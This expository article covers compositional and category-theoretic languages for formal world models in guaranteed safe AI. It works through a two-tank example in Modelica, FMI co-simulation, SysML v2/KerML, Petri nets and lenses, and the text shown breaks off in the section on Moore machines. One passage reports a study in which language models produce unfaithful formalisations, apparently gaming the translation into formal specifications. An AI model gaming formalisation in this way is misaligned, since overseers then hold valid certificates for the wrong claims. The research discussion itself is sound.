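# Compositional and category-theoretic languages for formal world models

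## What is a compositional formal world model?

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its environment can behave, precise enough for a computer to check claims about it. The system might be a pump controller, a power grid or a vaccine supply chain. The environment is whatever the system acts on and whatever acts on it. A world model is compositional when it is built from submodels and its meaning follows from their meanings and how they connect. Engineers have built models out of parts for decades, in languages such as Modelica, which describes machines by equations. More recently, mathematicians have used category theory, an abstract theory of how things chain together, to work out what the connections mean. AI safety research has given both traditions a new use, because proving that an AI system will do no physical harm requires a description of the physical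 world.

### Why a safety proof needs a model of the surroundings

An engineer can prove many properties of a program that controls the inflow to a water tank from its source code alone, for example that the program never crashes, or that a small error in a sensor reading changes its output only slightly. But to prove that the tank never overflows, the engineer also has to write down how the water level responds to the inflow, because the code doesn't include this.

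In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) makes this argument for AI systems in general, writing that a specification about inputs and outputs can define a property like adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that someone has tampered with), but not "any physical kind of safety". The document set out a research programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the same year, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, with three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world. The specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an inspectable certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

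A small plant shows all three at work. Two equal tanks stand in cascade: water runs into the upper tank, out through a hole into the lower tank, and from there to a drain. Write h1 and h2 for the levels in metres and t for time in minutes. The inflow u lies between 0 and 1 metre per minute, where the unit is the rate at which the water would raise the level of a tank with no outlet. The world model is a pair of equations:

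```
dh1/dt = u - 0.5 h1
dh2/dt = 0.5 h1 - 0.25 h2
```

The upper tank drains at a rate proportional to its depth. The tanks have the same floor area, so this outflow raises the lower level as fast as it lowers the upper one. At the same depth, the lower tank drains half as fast as the upper. If u stays at 1, the upper level settles at 2 metres and the lower at 4, where inflow and outflow balance.

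If the walls of the lower tank are 4.5 metres high, a reasonable specification is that h2 never exceeds 4.5 when both tanks start empty and the inflow u stays between 0 and 1. An engineer could simulate a thousand inflow histories without seeing an overflow, but infinitely many would remain untested. A short proof covers them all. It uses the box of states in which h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 lies between 0 and 4. On the edge h1 = 2, the upper level changes at the rate u - 1, which is never positive. On the edge h2 = 4, the lower level changes at the rate 0.5 h1 - 1, which is never positive while h1 is at most 2. An empty tank's level cannot fall, so the plant cannot leave through the edges h1 = 0 or h2 = 0 either. A plant that starts inside the box therefore stays inside it, and h2 never exceeds 4 metres.

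The box is a certificate, which is a mathematical object that shows a specification holds and is easier to check than to find. Once somebody has thought of the numbers 2 and 4, anybody can verify the box by checking its four edges. Dalrymple wants certificates because a powerful AI system that nobody fully trusts can search for the proof, and a checker simple enough for people to verify by hand can then determine whether the proof is right. The specifications in that programme are harder than the one about the tanks. One example is an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

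### What a computer can check

A modelling language has a syntax, which determines which expressions are well formed, and a semantics, which assigns a mathematical meaning to each well-formed expression. The first tank equation is written as a row of symbols, and its meaning is a function that takes a starting level and a history of inflow and returns a history of the level. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, explain compositional semantics with ordinary programs. If each program means a function, and "run p, then run p′" means the function for p followed by the function for p′, then the meaning of the combined program depends only on the meanings of p and p′.

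Many working scientific models have no semantics of this kind. *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (Topos Institute, 2024) distinguishes a model from an "analysis recipe", a program that carries out some calculation related to the model. A computer can run the recipe, but it can't use the model itself, because papers and code comments are where the model is described, including assumptions such as that a rocket's fin is perfectly rigid.

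To be connected to others, a submodel needs an interface, which is the set of variables through which it affects, or is affected by, anything outside it. The upper tank's interface consists of its inflow u and its outflow q = 0.5 h1, while its level h1 is internal. The lower tank takes q as input and exposes h2.

A computer can now check three things. First, it can check that each expression is well formed, and reject an equation that ends in a stray minus sign. Second, it can check that the parts fit together. Suppose somebody connects the lower tank to the level h1 instead of the outflow 0.5 h1. If the interfaces carry only plain numbers, a simulator will run the model, and the lower level will climb towards 8 metres. If they carry units, a checker can reject the connection, because h1 is in metres and the lower tank needs metres per minute. Most programs, as Topos Institute points out,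 work with plain numbers and leave the units to whoever reads the output. Third, a computer can check that a specification follows from the model, as in the tank example, which used the four edges of the box.

None of these checks shows that the model accurately describes the plant. If scale builds up in the lower outlet and the coefficient drops from 0.25 to 0.2, a full inflow brings the lower level to 5 metres and water runs over the wall. The proof using the box is still correct for the original equations. Even with clean outlets, those equations are a simplification, since the flow through a real hole is more nearly proportional to the square root of the depth. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes the general point that guarantees hold in the ideal model, and their consequences for reality depend on how well the model describes it.

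*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes this an objection to guaranteed safe AI. If an agent chooses among models none of which can represent the truth, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. The objection is sound, but it is strongest when the model is the agent's own. In Dalrymple's design the model is separate from the agent, and teams of people must audit it before anyone treats it as ground truth, so the language has to be readable by humans as well as suitable for formal proof. The auditors then have to ensure that the model can represent the truth. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann accepts that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. One partial remedy proposed there is to keep comparing incoming observations with the model while the system runs. This would work rather well for the tanks.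 No permitted inflow can raise the lower tank's level from empty to more than 4 metres, so a sensor reading of 4.1 metres would contradict the model while the level was still 40 centimetres below the top of the tank.

The specification can also be wrong, because somebody has to translate it from ordinary language. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which tests two language models on 303 reasoning problems, identifies this as a potential gap for guaranteed safe AI, since a formal system guarantees that a proof is valid but not that the translation is correct. Some of the samples are small (29 unfaithful errors in one analysis), but the logical point does not depend on them. A person judged that "the tank never overflows" means "h2 never exceeds 4.5", and an engineer who forgot about the upper tank's walls would get a valid certificate for the wrong claim.

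### Boxes, wires and categories

Category theory is useful here because it describes mathematically how things chain together. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Chaining an arrow from A to B with an arrow from B to C gives an arrow from A to C. Every object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is chained with unchanged. In a longer chain, the way the arrows are grouped doesn't affect the result. Fong and Spivak (2018) explain this last condition in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* by saying that a chain of chains is itself a long chain.

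For the plant, the objects can be kinds of signal, such as a flow over time or a level over time, and the arrows can be devices that turn one signal into another. If both tanks start empty, the upper tank is an arrow from flow to flow, since it turns a history of u into a history of q. The lower tank is an arrow from flow to level. Feeding q into the lower tank gives the arrow for the whole cascade. Algebraically, this substitutes 0.5 h1 for q in the equation dh2/dt = q - 0.25 h2. The identity arrow on flows is an ideal pipe that passes water on without storing or delaying it. If there were a third tank below, joining the upper pair first or the lower pair first would give the same plant.

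Joining boxes end to end in this way is called sequential composition, and it requires the output of each box to match the input of the next. Parallel composition places two boxes side by side with no interaction between them, so it has no such requirement. For example, two separate cascades form a parallel composite with two inflows and two final levels.

A string diagram is a picture of boxes and wires that stands for an exact expression built with these two operations. The cascade looks like this:

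```
── u ──[ upper tank ]── q ──[ lower tank ]── h2 ──
```

The diagram reads from left to right. Each wire is an object, here a kind of signal, and each box is an arrow. Boxes on the same wire compose in sequence, boxes one above the other compose in parallel, and a wire with no box is an identity. With a second cascade underneath, the diagram can be read either as two plants of two tanks each or as a pair of upper tanks followed by a pair of lower tanks. These readings are equal by an algebraic law described in *Programs as Diagrams* (2022), so the diagram needs no brackets.

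*String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) states the theorem that justifies the word "exact". In a symmetric monoidal category, which has both sequential and parallel composition and allows wires to cross, two arrows can be proved equal from the general laws if and only if they have the same diagram.

The theorem covers only equalities that follow from those general laws. Swapping the two tanks, so that the slow-draining one is on top, changes the diagram. The flow into the drain is still the same function of u, because both tanks are linear and start empty. The levels change, however, since the upper tank can now fill to 4 metres. Deriving either fact requires knowing what the boxes mean.

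That meaning comes from a functor, a map from one category to another that preserves chaining and identities. Piedeleu and Zanasi describe compositional semantics as a functor that takes diagrams to what they represent, so joining two diagrams joins their behaviours. A cruder functor on the tanks keeps only the value each box settles at under a constant input. The upper tank sends a steady inflow u to a steady outflow u, and the lower tank sends a steady flow q to a steady level 4q. Chaining these maps sends u to 4u, which matches the result of solving the two differential equations together. A box's output can also be random. The natural setting is then a Markov category, where an arrow behaves like a rule that assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs.

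### The case for building from parts

The simplest argument for compositional models is that their parts can be reused. Topos Institute gives the example of a resistor in Modelica, whose entire submodel is the equation V = IR. This submodel can stand alone, and a larger circuit may later add that current is the rate of change of charge. Similarly, the upper tank's equation can be used in any plant with a similar tank, provided the new plant supplies a flow.

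Revisions also stay local. When measurements show that the lower outlet drains at 0.2, an engineer changes one constant in one submodel. Current version control tools record such edits as inserted and deleted text. Topos Institute wants them recorded as changes to the model, with the person, the date and the measurement that prompted them. The proof also divides by submodel. The bound h1 ≤ 2 still holds because the upper tank has not changed, so only the argument about h2 needs redoing. The old argument fails, correctly, because the best bound on h2 is now 5 metres.

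Checking a system part by part matters most for safety. Fong and Spivak describe a machine with a sensor, a controller and a motor. The sensor keeps its reading within, say, 5 centimetres of the true distance. The controller sends "go" within one second whenever the reading is safe, and the motor turns the signal into acceleration. If engineers write each of these relationships in a formal logic, standard proof techniques can combine them into a property of the whole machine. An assume-guarantee contract states such a relationship as a guarantee that holds whenever the part's environment meets a stated assumption.

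In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (2023), davidad (the name Dalrymple goes by) and Lynch make fairly modest claims for the approach. Real systems mix continuous physics, discrete switches and noise, and are only partly understood, so exact solutions are generally out of reach. davidad and Lynch hope that a compositional framework would give every model a well-defined meaning against which people could compare fast approximations, including ones from machine learning. They do not rest their case on the framework making such systems much easier to solve. They contrast this with a model that exists only as 100,000 lines of "mathematically ill-specified Python code", whose behaviour on untried inputs is very hard to reason about. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists both compositional verification and world models with formal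 guarantees among its research directions, and describes such models as still "challenging to construct". Composition helps people organise what they know about a plant, but they still have to find out facts such as how fast the outlet drains.

A connection between components may or may not have a direction. The wire from the upper tank to the lower one has a direction because the water in the lower tank doesn't affect the flow from the upper one. If the tanks instead sit side by side, joined by a pipe at the bottom, the flow depends on both levels and can reverse. Neither tank then has an output that fixes the other's input, and the connection is better seen as variables that the two tanks share. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) covers both kinds of connection, as well as systems that are joined by gluing parts together. It requires no single definition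 of "system", because it treats each systems theory as one choice of what counts as a system, an interface and a way of composing.

Determining which properties survive composition is harder. Libkind and Myers use the term "compositionality theorem" for a method that derives facts about the whole from facts about the parts and the process that connects them, and they warn that the behaviour of the parts does not always determine the behaviour of the whole. Fong and Spivak attribute this to observation, which discards details that sometimes matter once the parts interact. In the tank example, settling levels compose, as the functor above showed, but settling times do not. After a sudden full inflow, the upper tank's outflow reaches 95 per cent of its final value in about 6 minutes. The lower tank alone, given a sudden steady flow, takes about 12 minutes, and the cascade takes 14.7. Replacing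 the upper tank with a pipe that delivers the water unchanged after 6 minutes leaves the separate times at 6 and 12 minutes, but the whole then takes 18.

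## How do Modelica, FMI and SysML combine component models?

Engineers can combine the equations that describe components, but not the settling times that follow from them. In Modelica, an engineer writes each component as a few equations and lists which components are connected, and a compiler assembles one system of equations for the whole plant. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) lets a supplier hand over a finished submodel for someone else's software to run. Engineers use SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, to record a product's parts, connections and requirements, often before anyone has equations for them.

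### Components as equations

A Modelica equation relates variables without specifying which one to compute from the others, whereas an assignment in most programming languages computes the right-hand side and stores the result in the variable on the left. *Rumoca* (2026), which presents a Modelica compiler, gives the example m dv/dt = -kx - cv, the law for a mass on a damped spring. The compiler works out which variable to solve for once it has the complete model. Modellers call such components acausal because their inputs and outputs aren't fixed in advance.

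This suits two-way connections, such as the pipe at the bottom of two tanks that stand side by side. Water enters tank 1 at the rate u and leaves through a drain under tank 2. The pipe carries water from tank 1 to tank 2 at the rate 0.5(h1 - h2), which is negative when tank 2 is fuller. Leaving out units, the plant looks like this in Modelica:

```
connector Port
  Real h;         // level at the port
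  flow Real q;    // water entering the component
end Port;

model Source
  Port a;
  parameter Real u = 1;
equation
  a.q = -u;
end Source;

model Tank
  Port a;
  Real h(start = 0, fixed = true);
equation
  a.h = h;
  der(h) = a.q;
end Tank;

model Pipe
  Port a, b;
equation
  a.q = 0.5*(a.h - b.h);
  a.q + b.q = 0;
end Pipe;

model Drain
  Port a;
equation
  a.q = 0.25*a.h;
end Drain;

model Plant
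  Source source;  Tank t1, t2;  Pipe pipe;  Drain drain;
equation
  connect(source.a, t1.a);
  connect(t1.a, pipe.a);
  connect(pipe.b, t2.a);
  connect(t2.a, drain.a);
end Plant;
```

Here `der(h)` is the rate of change of h. A positive q means water is entering a component, so the source, which only supplies water, has a flow of -u. No component refers to any other, so the tank's equations would be the same in a plant with five pipes.

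### What a connection adds

The level h in `Port` is a potential variable, and q, with the keyword `flow`, is a flow variable. The rule for joining them is in the Modelica Association's *Chapter 9 Connectors and Connections*, part of the language specification. The compiler gathers all ports that touch into a connection set. Within a set, the potentials are equal and the flows sum to zero. The plant has two sets, which give six equations:

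```
source.a.h = t1.a.h          pipe.b.h = t2.a.h
t1.a.h = pipe.a.h            t2.a.h = drain.a.h
source.a.q + t1.a.q + pipe.a.q = 0
pipe.b.q + t2.a.q + drain.a.q = 0
```

The physical reason for the rule is that a junction has no volume in which to store anything. According to documentation from Altair, an engineering software company, library designers derive a connector by writing the balance equations for a small volume and then letting that volume shrink to zero. Real fluid libraries, such as the one in Wolfram's System Modeler, use pressure as the potential and mass flow as the flow. This example can use level instead of pressure because both tanks hold the same liquid and stand on the same floor.

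The compiler sets the flow through an unconnected port to zero, so a pipe with an unconnected end behaves as if it were capped. If the port belongs to the enclosing model, its flow enters the sum with a minus sign, because water entering that model is supplied to the parts inside. This lets engineers use a finished plant as a component of a larger one.

Substituting the connection equations into the component equations leaves two:

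```
dh1/dt = u - 0.5 (h1 - h2)
dh2/dt = 0.5 (h1 - h2) - 0.25 h2
```

With u at 1, the drain carries 1 metre per minute only when h2 is 4. The pipe needs a level difference of 2 metres to carry the same flow, so h1 settles at 6, compared with 2 in the one-way cascade. If tank 1 has walls 4.5 metres high, like tank 2, it overflows after about 12 minutes of full inflow.

Replacing `0.5*(a.h - b.h)` with `0.5*a.h` turns the pipe back into a hole that empties into the open air and brings h1 back to 2. The connection rules don't detect this change, because the ports and the four `connect` statements stay the same. They do detect the earlier mistake of feeding a level into a tank that needs a flow, because a flow variable can connect only to another flow variable. Library authors can also attach the name of the liquid to each port, and the compiler then rejects a connection between water and oil.

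The two-way pipe also changes the safety proof. The box 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 6, 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 4 still works as a certificate, but the check on the edge h1 = 6 now relies on h2 ≤ 4, and the check on the edge h2 = 4 relies on h1 ≤ 6. In the cascade, an engineer could bound the upper tank without knowing anything about the lower one.

### Flattening and counting

The Modelica Association's *Modelica® Language Specification version 3.7-dev* defines a model's meaning by rules for translating it into a flat list of variables and equations. This translation, called flattening, expands inherited definitions, fills in parameters and replaces connections with equations. For a model meant for simulation, the result is a hybrid system of differential-algebraic equations (DAEs). Differential equations give rates of change, algebraic equations hold at every instant, and "hybrid" means that events can also cause sudden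 changes. For example, the bouncing ball in *Rumoca* has a differential equation for its fall and a `when` clause that resets its motion at an event.

A flattened model is easy to describe because it consists of the components' equations plus the connection equations, but the components are no longer separate. Category theorists instead keep the pattern of connections as its own mathematical object, called a wiring diagram.

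The flat plant has 14 unknowns: a level and a flow at each of six ports, and the level inside each tank. The components supply eight equations and the connections six, so there are as many equations as unknowns, as a simulation requires. Since version 3.0 of the language, every component has also had to balance on its own, with each flow variable at a port counted as one equation that the surroundings will supply. The tank balances because it has three unknowns (`a.h`, `a.q` and `h`), two equations and one flow variable. The Modelica Association applies the same count to an electrical capacitor, which has five unknowns, three equations and two flow variables. Without the equation for its voltage, the capacitor would have only four equations for five unknowns, counting the flow variables. Olsson, Otter and colleagues explain in *Balanced Models in Modelica 3.0 for Increased Model Quality*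 that this rule lets a tool check each model only once, on its own.

Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution. If two balanced sources connect directly to each other, together they have four equations for four unknowns. But the flow equation then requires -1 - 1 = 0, which is impossible, and no equation determines the level. According to the specification, meeting all its restrictions doesn't guarantee that a model can be initialised or simulated.

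### Index reduction and simulation

Some models have a solution but need further processing before a numerical solver can find it. Connecting the tanks directly, without the pipe, represents an opening so wide that their levels are always equal. The flat model then contains a differential equation for each tank and the constraint h1 = h2. To move forward in time, the solver must compute how the arriving water divides between the tanks, and no single equation gives this.

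The compiler finds it by differentiating the constraint. If the levels are always equal, they must also rise equally fast, so each tank gets half of the net flow. One equation remains:

```
dh/dt = 0.5 (u - 0.25 h)
```

This step is called index reduction. The index of a DAE is roughly the number of times one has to differentiate equations in it to get an ordinary differential equation for every variable. The directly connected tanks have an index of 2. According to version 3.4 of the Modelica Association's *Modelica®* specification, many models, such as mechanical ones, have an index of 2 or 3. A state is a value that the solver has to carry forward, and such a model has fewer states than its components have in total. For example, each tank has one state on its own, and the connected pair also has one.

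Whether a tank's level counts as a separate state therefore depends on the tank's neighbours, and compilers often do this analysis on the flat model. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues argue in *Towards the separate compilation of Modelica* that this limits model size. They work on interfaces that would let a compiler reduce the index of an incomplete model.

Events make the problem harder. If the wide opening has a gate, the plant has two state variables when the gate is shut and one when it is open. If the levels differ when the gate opens, both jump. *Fondements mathématiques des langages de modélisation de systèmes physiques* (2020) provides a theory for models whose equations change at such events. It treats continuous time as a sequence of infinitely small steps, so one framework covers both smooth motion and sudden changes. It also derives criteria for accepting or rejecting these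 models.

After these transformations, the solver finds starting values consistent with all the equations and then simulates forward in time. The specification defines the equations that the result should satisfy "as well as possible" but doesn't prescribe a solver, so two tools can produce slightly different curves from the same model and both comply. This definition is close to the fixed reference for approximate methods that davidad and Lynch wanted.

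### Exchanging finished submodels

The Modelica Association's *FMI 3.0* (2022), which announces the standard's third version, calls FMI the most widely adopted format for exchanging simulation models. Engineers exchange a file called a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU), a zip archive that contains compiled code, source code or both. The standard specifies how other software sets the FMU's inputs, runs its computations and reads its outputs.

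The Modelica Association distinguishes two main ways to run a unit. In model exchange, the unit supplies its equations in executable form, and the importing tool's solver advances time, sets the states and handles events. In co-simulation, the unit includes its own solver. The importing tool gives it inputs, has it advance by some interval and reads the outputs at the end. A third interface, scheduled execution, is for simulating software that runs on a schedule, such as the code in a car's controllers.

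Compiled code lets a supplier protect a design, but it also hides the equations needed to check the four edges of a box. A unit also has fixed inputs and outputs, so the engineer has to cut the two-way connection somewhere. For example, unit A can contain tank 1 and the pipe, receiving h2 and returning the pipe flow, while unit B contains tank 2 and the drain, receiving the flow and returning h2.

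In co-simulation, these units exchange values only at intervals. The simplest scheme holds each value constant in between. With an interval of one minute, empty tanks and a full inflow, unit A keeps h2 fixed at 0 for the first minute and sends out enough water to raise a tank by 21 centimetres. Unit B keeps the flow fixed at 0 for the same minute, so it receives none of that water. After five minutes, the co-simulation puts h2 at 1.25 metres, whereas solving the two equations together gives 1.44. Because the co-simulation underestimates the level, a safety check based on it could miss an overflow.

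The one-minute version eventually settles at the correct levels, but a three-minute version never does. After eight exchanges, its h2 is 4.53 metres, which is above the wall, although the box proves that h2 can't exceed 4. The swings then grow by about 17 per cent per exchange. The plant is stable and each unit can solve its own equation exactly, so the instability comes entirely from the exchange. For these tanks and this scheme, it begins at an interval of about 2.6 minutes. An engineer can exchange values more often, or let each unit extrapolate its input instead of holding it constant. But choosing a safe interval requires knowing roughly how strongly the units affect each other, which is hard to learn from compiled code.

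Index reduction causes a subtler error. Once a unit has replaced h1 = h2 with the condition that both levels rise at the same rate, small numerical errors can make the levels drift apart, because nothing corrects the difference. A Modelica Association (2025) extension for exchanging differential-algebraic systems is meant to avoid index reduction inside units, partly to handle this drift better.

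### From diagrams to logic in SysML

SysML comes from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium. Version 1 is a profile of UML, a diagram language for software, which means it adds labels and restrictions to UML instead of defining a new language. *LLM-Assisted Semantic Alignment and Integration in Collaborative Model-Based Systems Engineering* (2025) attributes ambiguities in the meaning of v1 models to this design. OMG publishes exact semantics for an executable subset of UML, but v1 diagrams can use constructs outside that subset. For example, a plain line between two tanks could mean a pipe, a one-way flow or only that both tanks belong to the same plant.

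Version 2 has a new foundation, the Kernel Modeling Language (KerML), and a full text notation. The tanks could begin like this:

```
part def Tank {
  attribute level : ScalarValues::Real;
}
part plant {
  part t1 : Tank;
  part t2 : Tank;
  connect t1 to t2;
}
```

The text separates the definition of a tank from its two usages. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) lists this distinction among the systematic changes in v2. The connection still has no equation, so an engineer would have to add one or link the model to a tool that has one.

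OMG's *Kernel Modeling Language (KerML)* (2023), a beta specification, divides the language into three layers. The Root layer provides syntax and has no meaning in terms of the modelled system. The Core layer has a semantics in first-order logic. The Kernel layer, which includes connectors and behaviours, gets its meaning from library models written in KerML itself. For example, any data type an engineer declares must specialise the library's general type of data values, and a tool can insert that link automatically.

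The Core semantics relates the names in a model to sets of sequences. In a universe with two tanks, t1 and t2, a feature `neighbour` that points from one tank to another can mean the set containing (t1, p, t2), where p is a marker that distinguishes repeated values and records their order. The name `Tank` covers the one-element sequences (t1) and (t2). *An Analysis of the Semantic Foundation of KerML and SysML v2* (Almeida, Ferreira Pires and colleagues, 2024) explains that `Tank` also covers (t1, p, t2), because that sequence ends in a tank. If the model defines `OpenTank` as a kind of `Tank`, every sequence under `OpenTank` must also be under `Tank`. If the model allows a tank at most one neighbour, a universe in which t1 has two neighbours doesn't fit the model.

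The universe also includes actions, so logic can classify a completed run of the plant in the same way as a tank. According to sim4edu's *Chapter 8. Semantics*, Conrad Bock, one of KerML's main authors, sees the main purpose of the semantics as checking whether a recorded run conforms to the model, not prescribing how to produce one. The chapter criticises this view as too narrow. Proving that a property holds in every possible run, such as the safety property "h2 never exceeds 4.5", requires a definition of when an interpretation satisfies a formula, and KerML 1 has none. The chapter supplies one for a fragment of the language in which features have no features of their own and values have no order or repetition.

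Another criticism, in sim4edu's *Part II. The Kernel Modeling Language (KerML)*, is that KerML and SysML ignore the difference between systems that change in jumps and those that change continuously. For the tanks, this matters more than the details of the sequences, because two differential equations describe all the plant's behaviour. OMG addresses this in separate specifications, including a SysML-Modelica Transformation and an extension for simulating physical interaction. The extension's current version dates from 2021, before SysML v2.

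### Versions and tools

OMG adopted SysML v2 in July 2025, together with KerML and a programming interface that lets tools query and update models. The current formal versions, SysML 2.0 (OMG, 2025) and KerML 1.0 (OMG, *Kernel Modeling Language*, 2025), both date from September 2025. The last version of SysML v1 was 1.7, from June 2024. DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft international standard for SysML v2 as under way since April 2026 (*OMG Systems Modeling Language™ (SysML®) v2.0*).

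The SysML 2.0 and KerML specifications don't yet agree everywhere. Wang (2025), in *Inconsistency between SysML 2.0 and KerML standard in MOF definition*, reported that they translate the same elements of the metamodel (the model that defines the language's constructs) differently: an enumeration becomes an `EnumerationDefinition` under one and a `DataType` under the other. OMG filed the issue with the group revising SysML for version 2.1, and it was still open in January 2026. openCAESAR used formal tools to find deeper mistakes while translating a beta of SysML v2 into an ontology language. *Two Unsatisfiable Metaclasses In SysML v2* (2023) reported that two constructs had contradictory constraints, so no model could contain a valid instance of either.

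OMG's *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025) quotes Ansys, PTC, Siemens and other vendors on their support for v2, and Obeo on an open-source editor called SysON. These are the vendors' own statements, and the test suite for checking tools against the specification was still under development at the time.

A year later, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) described a system that uses a production conformance checker to correct a language model's output. The language model drafts SysML v2 from an English description, the checker lists the errors, and the language model revises its draft until none remain. LaVoie and colleagues tried this on 151 descriptions with four language models, making 604 cases. Zero errors means that the text is valid SysML v2,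 which is useful but fairly weak, because a description of a plant without a drain can also be valid.

### Getting the models into provers

Modelica's specification gives a formal grammar but defines the language's meaning in English, which a theorem prover can't use directly. *Towards a UTP semantics for Modelica*, by Foster, Thiele and colleagues, translates the language's continuous models into Unifying Theories of Programming, a framework that represents programs and physical behaviour as mathematical relations. The work uses Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof. *Towards a Formalized Modelica Subset*, by Satabin, Colaço and Pagano (2015), proposes a subset for safety-critical embedded software that could be formalised entirely, and sketches how. Neither project covers the full language.

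In *Formalised Cosimulation Models*, Zeyda, Ouy and colleagues use the same framework in Isabelle to prove properties of co-simulations, with an industrial railway system as their case study. Such a proof can cover the exchange of values between units, where the three-minute tank simulation went wrong. For SysML v2, *LLM-Assisted Semantic Alignment and Integration in Collaborative Model-Based Systems Engineering* mentions translations to the tools Gamma and Imandra, which check contracts between components and whether a system can reach a given state.

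Such translations are necessary because none of these languages has proof built in. A Modelica simulation follows one inflow history and does not establish what happens under others. SysML v2 can state a requirement and, in a verification case, how engineers will check it, but another tool has to do the checking. To prove that h2 stays below 4.5 metres, somebody has to export the flat equations from Modelica to a prover and trust that the translation preserved their meaning.

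Probability is also missing. The flat form of a Modelica model consists of variables, equations, algorithms and events, none of which assigns a probability to an inflow. An engineer can use a random-number generator for u, but each run then produces only one history, so estimating the chance of overflow takes many runs and statistical analysis outside the model. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* proposes a way to record uncertainty in SysML models. KerML's logic can determine whether a run conforms to a model but cannot express how likely the run is.

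## How does category theory describe systems that connect?

A wiring diagram keeps the pattern of connections that a Modelica compiler discards when it flattens a model. The cascade's pattern has two slots, each for a device with one input and one output, and a wire from the output of one to the input of the other. An engineer can study this pattern without specifying the devices, then fill the slots with tanks, amplifiers or queues.

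### Patterns and the systems that fill them

An operad is a collection of patterns with a rule for nesting them. A pattern w has a list of inner interfaces I1, ..., In, one for each slot, and one outer interface J. In an operad of wiring diagrams, the slots are inner boxes, J is an outer box, and w consists of the wires between them. To nest one diagram in another, we draw it inside one of the other's slots and erase the border.

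An algebra for the operad supplies the systems. It assigns to each interface I a set S(I) of systems with that interface, and to each pattern w a function that takes the systems in the slots to the composite:

```
S(w): S(I1) × ... × S(In) → S(J)
```

These functions must respect nesting, which means that filling a three-slot pattern all at once gives the same system as joining two parts first and then attaching the third. One operad can have many algebras, so the same wiring diagram can join differential equations in one algebra and step-by-step machines in another.

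A different approach makes the systems the arrows of a symmetric monoidal category, as in the string diagram of the cascade, so each system needs a left and a right interface. Baez (2025), in *Double Categories of Open Systems*, points out that a rigid split between input and output suits engineered systems but is at best an approximation in nature, where a system that affects another is usually affected in return. Adding structure that lets wires bend back can remove the split. Libkind and Myers object on more practical grounds that if composition only works end to end, engineers have to design each interface for a particular connection, for example by listing a tank twice because two pipes will attach to it. In an operad, the wiring diagram can connect both pipes to the tank without changing the tank's interface.

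In their basic forms, both approaches leave out maps between systems. Without these maps, we can combine two models but can't express that one is a simplified version of the other, or that a certain curve is a solution.

### Gluing parts together

A Petri net describes how items move between places through transitions. Each transition uses up a fixed combination of items and produces another. An infection, for example, takes one susceptible and one infected person and leaves two infected people, while a recovery takes one infected person and leaves one recovered person. Libkind and Myers make such nets open by attaching ports to places. If infection and recovery are separate nets, connecting their "infected" ports merges the two "infected" places and gives the standard SIR model of an epidemic (susceptible, infected, recovered).

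Mathematically, an open net is a cospan, a pair of maps X → P ← Y from two interfaces into one system. In a structured cospan, the interfaces have less structure than the system. Here X and Y are finite sets of ports, and P is a net. To compose P with a second net Q that also has Y as an interface, one puts the nets side by side and merges the places that Y identifies. This operation, a pushout, determines the result only up to relabelling, so grouping three nets in two different ways gives nets that match but are not identical. *A Compositional Framework for Reaction Networks* (2017) avoids the problem by using equivalence classes of open systems as arrows. Baez objects that one cannot point to a particular node in an equivalence class. He prefers double categories, in which one kind of composition needs to be associative only up to isomorphism.

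We can also model the water in the tanks as a Petri net. Let A and B be the amounts in the two tanks, with a transition from A to B at rate 0.5 and another from B to nothing at rate 0.25. By the law of mass action, from chemistry, each transition runs at its rate constant times the product of the amounts it uses. This gives the cascade's equations without the inflow. Adding a third transition, from B back to A at rate 0.5, turns the hole into the two-way pipe. A more realistic outlet, whose flow depends on the square root of the depth, doesn't fit, because mass action can only multiply amounts. Stock-flow diagrams, which modellers use in public health, glue together in a similar way and allow any function for each flow.

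For general differential equations, Baez uses a decorated cospan. The interfaces and the system are then all finite sets of variables, and the equations are extra data, or a decoration, on the system's set. The two-way plant without its inflow splits into these parts:

```
pipe:    dh1/dt = -0.5 (h1 - h2)      dh2/dt = 0.5 (h1 - h2)
drain:   dh2/dt = -0.25 h2
```

Gluing them along h2 leaves two different rates of change for one variable. Baez adds the rates, which he calls "a nontrivial decision", and gets the same equation for h2 as the Modelica compiler. Adding the rates works for water because flows add, and it works for forces and chemical reactions for similar reasons. It gives the wrong result if two teams have each modelled the same drain, because the composite then drains twice as fast as the real tank.

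### Sharing variables

The behavioural approach of the control theorist Jan Willems defines a system as the set of all histories of its variables that its laws permit. The pipe is the set of triples of histories (h1, h2, q) with q = 0.5(h1 - h2) at every moment. Composing two systems keeps the combinations of histories that both permit and that agree on the shared variables. Imposing the same law twice rules out no further histories, so two copies of one drain have the same effect as one. A modeller whose tank really has two drains must therefore give each its own flow variable and write an equation that adds the flows.

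Baez uses "variable sharing" for both composition in Willems's style and gluing with cospans, whereas Libkind and Myers reserve the term for the first and call the second "port-plugging". Neither kind of composition needs a distinction between inputs and outputs.

### Feeding outputs into inputs

A Moore machine has a set of states S, inputs I and outputs O. A readout function S → O gives the output for each state, and an update function I × S → S gives the next state. Machines connect through lenses. A lens from an inner interface (I, O) to an outer interface (I′, O′) consists of two functions that run in opposite directions:

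```
f:  O → O'              makes the outer output from the inner outputs
f#: I' × O → I          makes the inner inputs from the outer input
                        and the inner outputs
```

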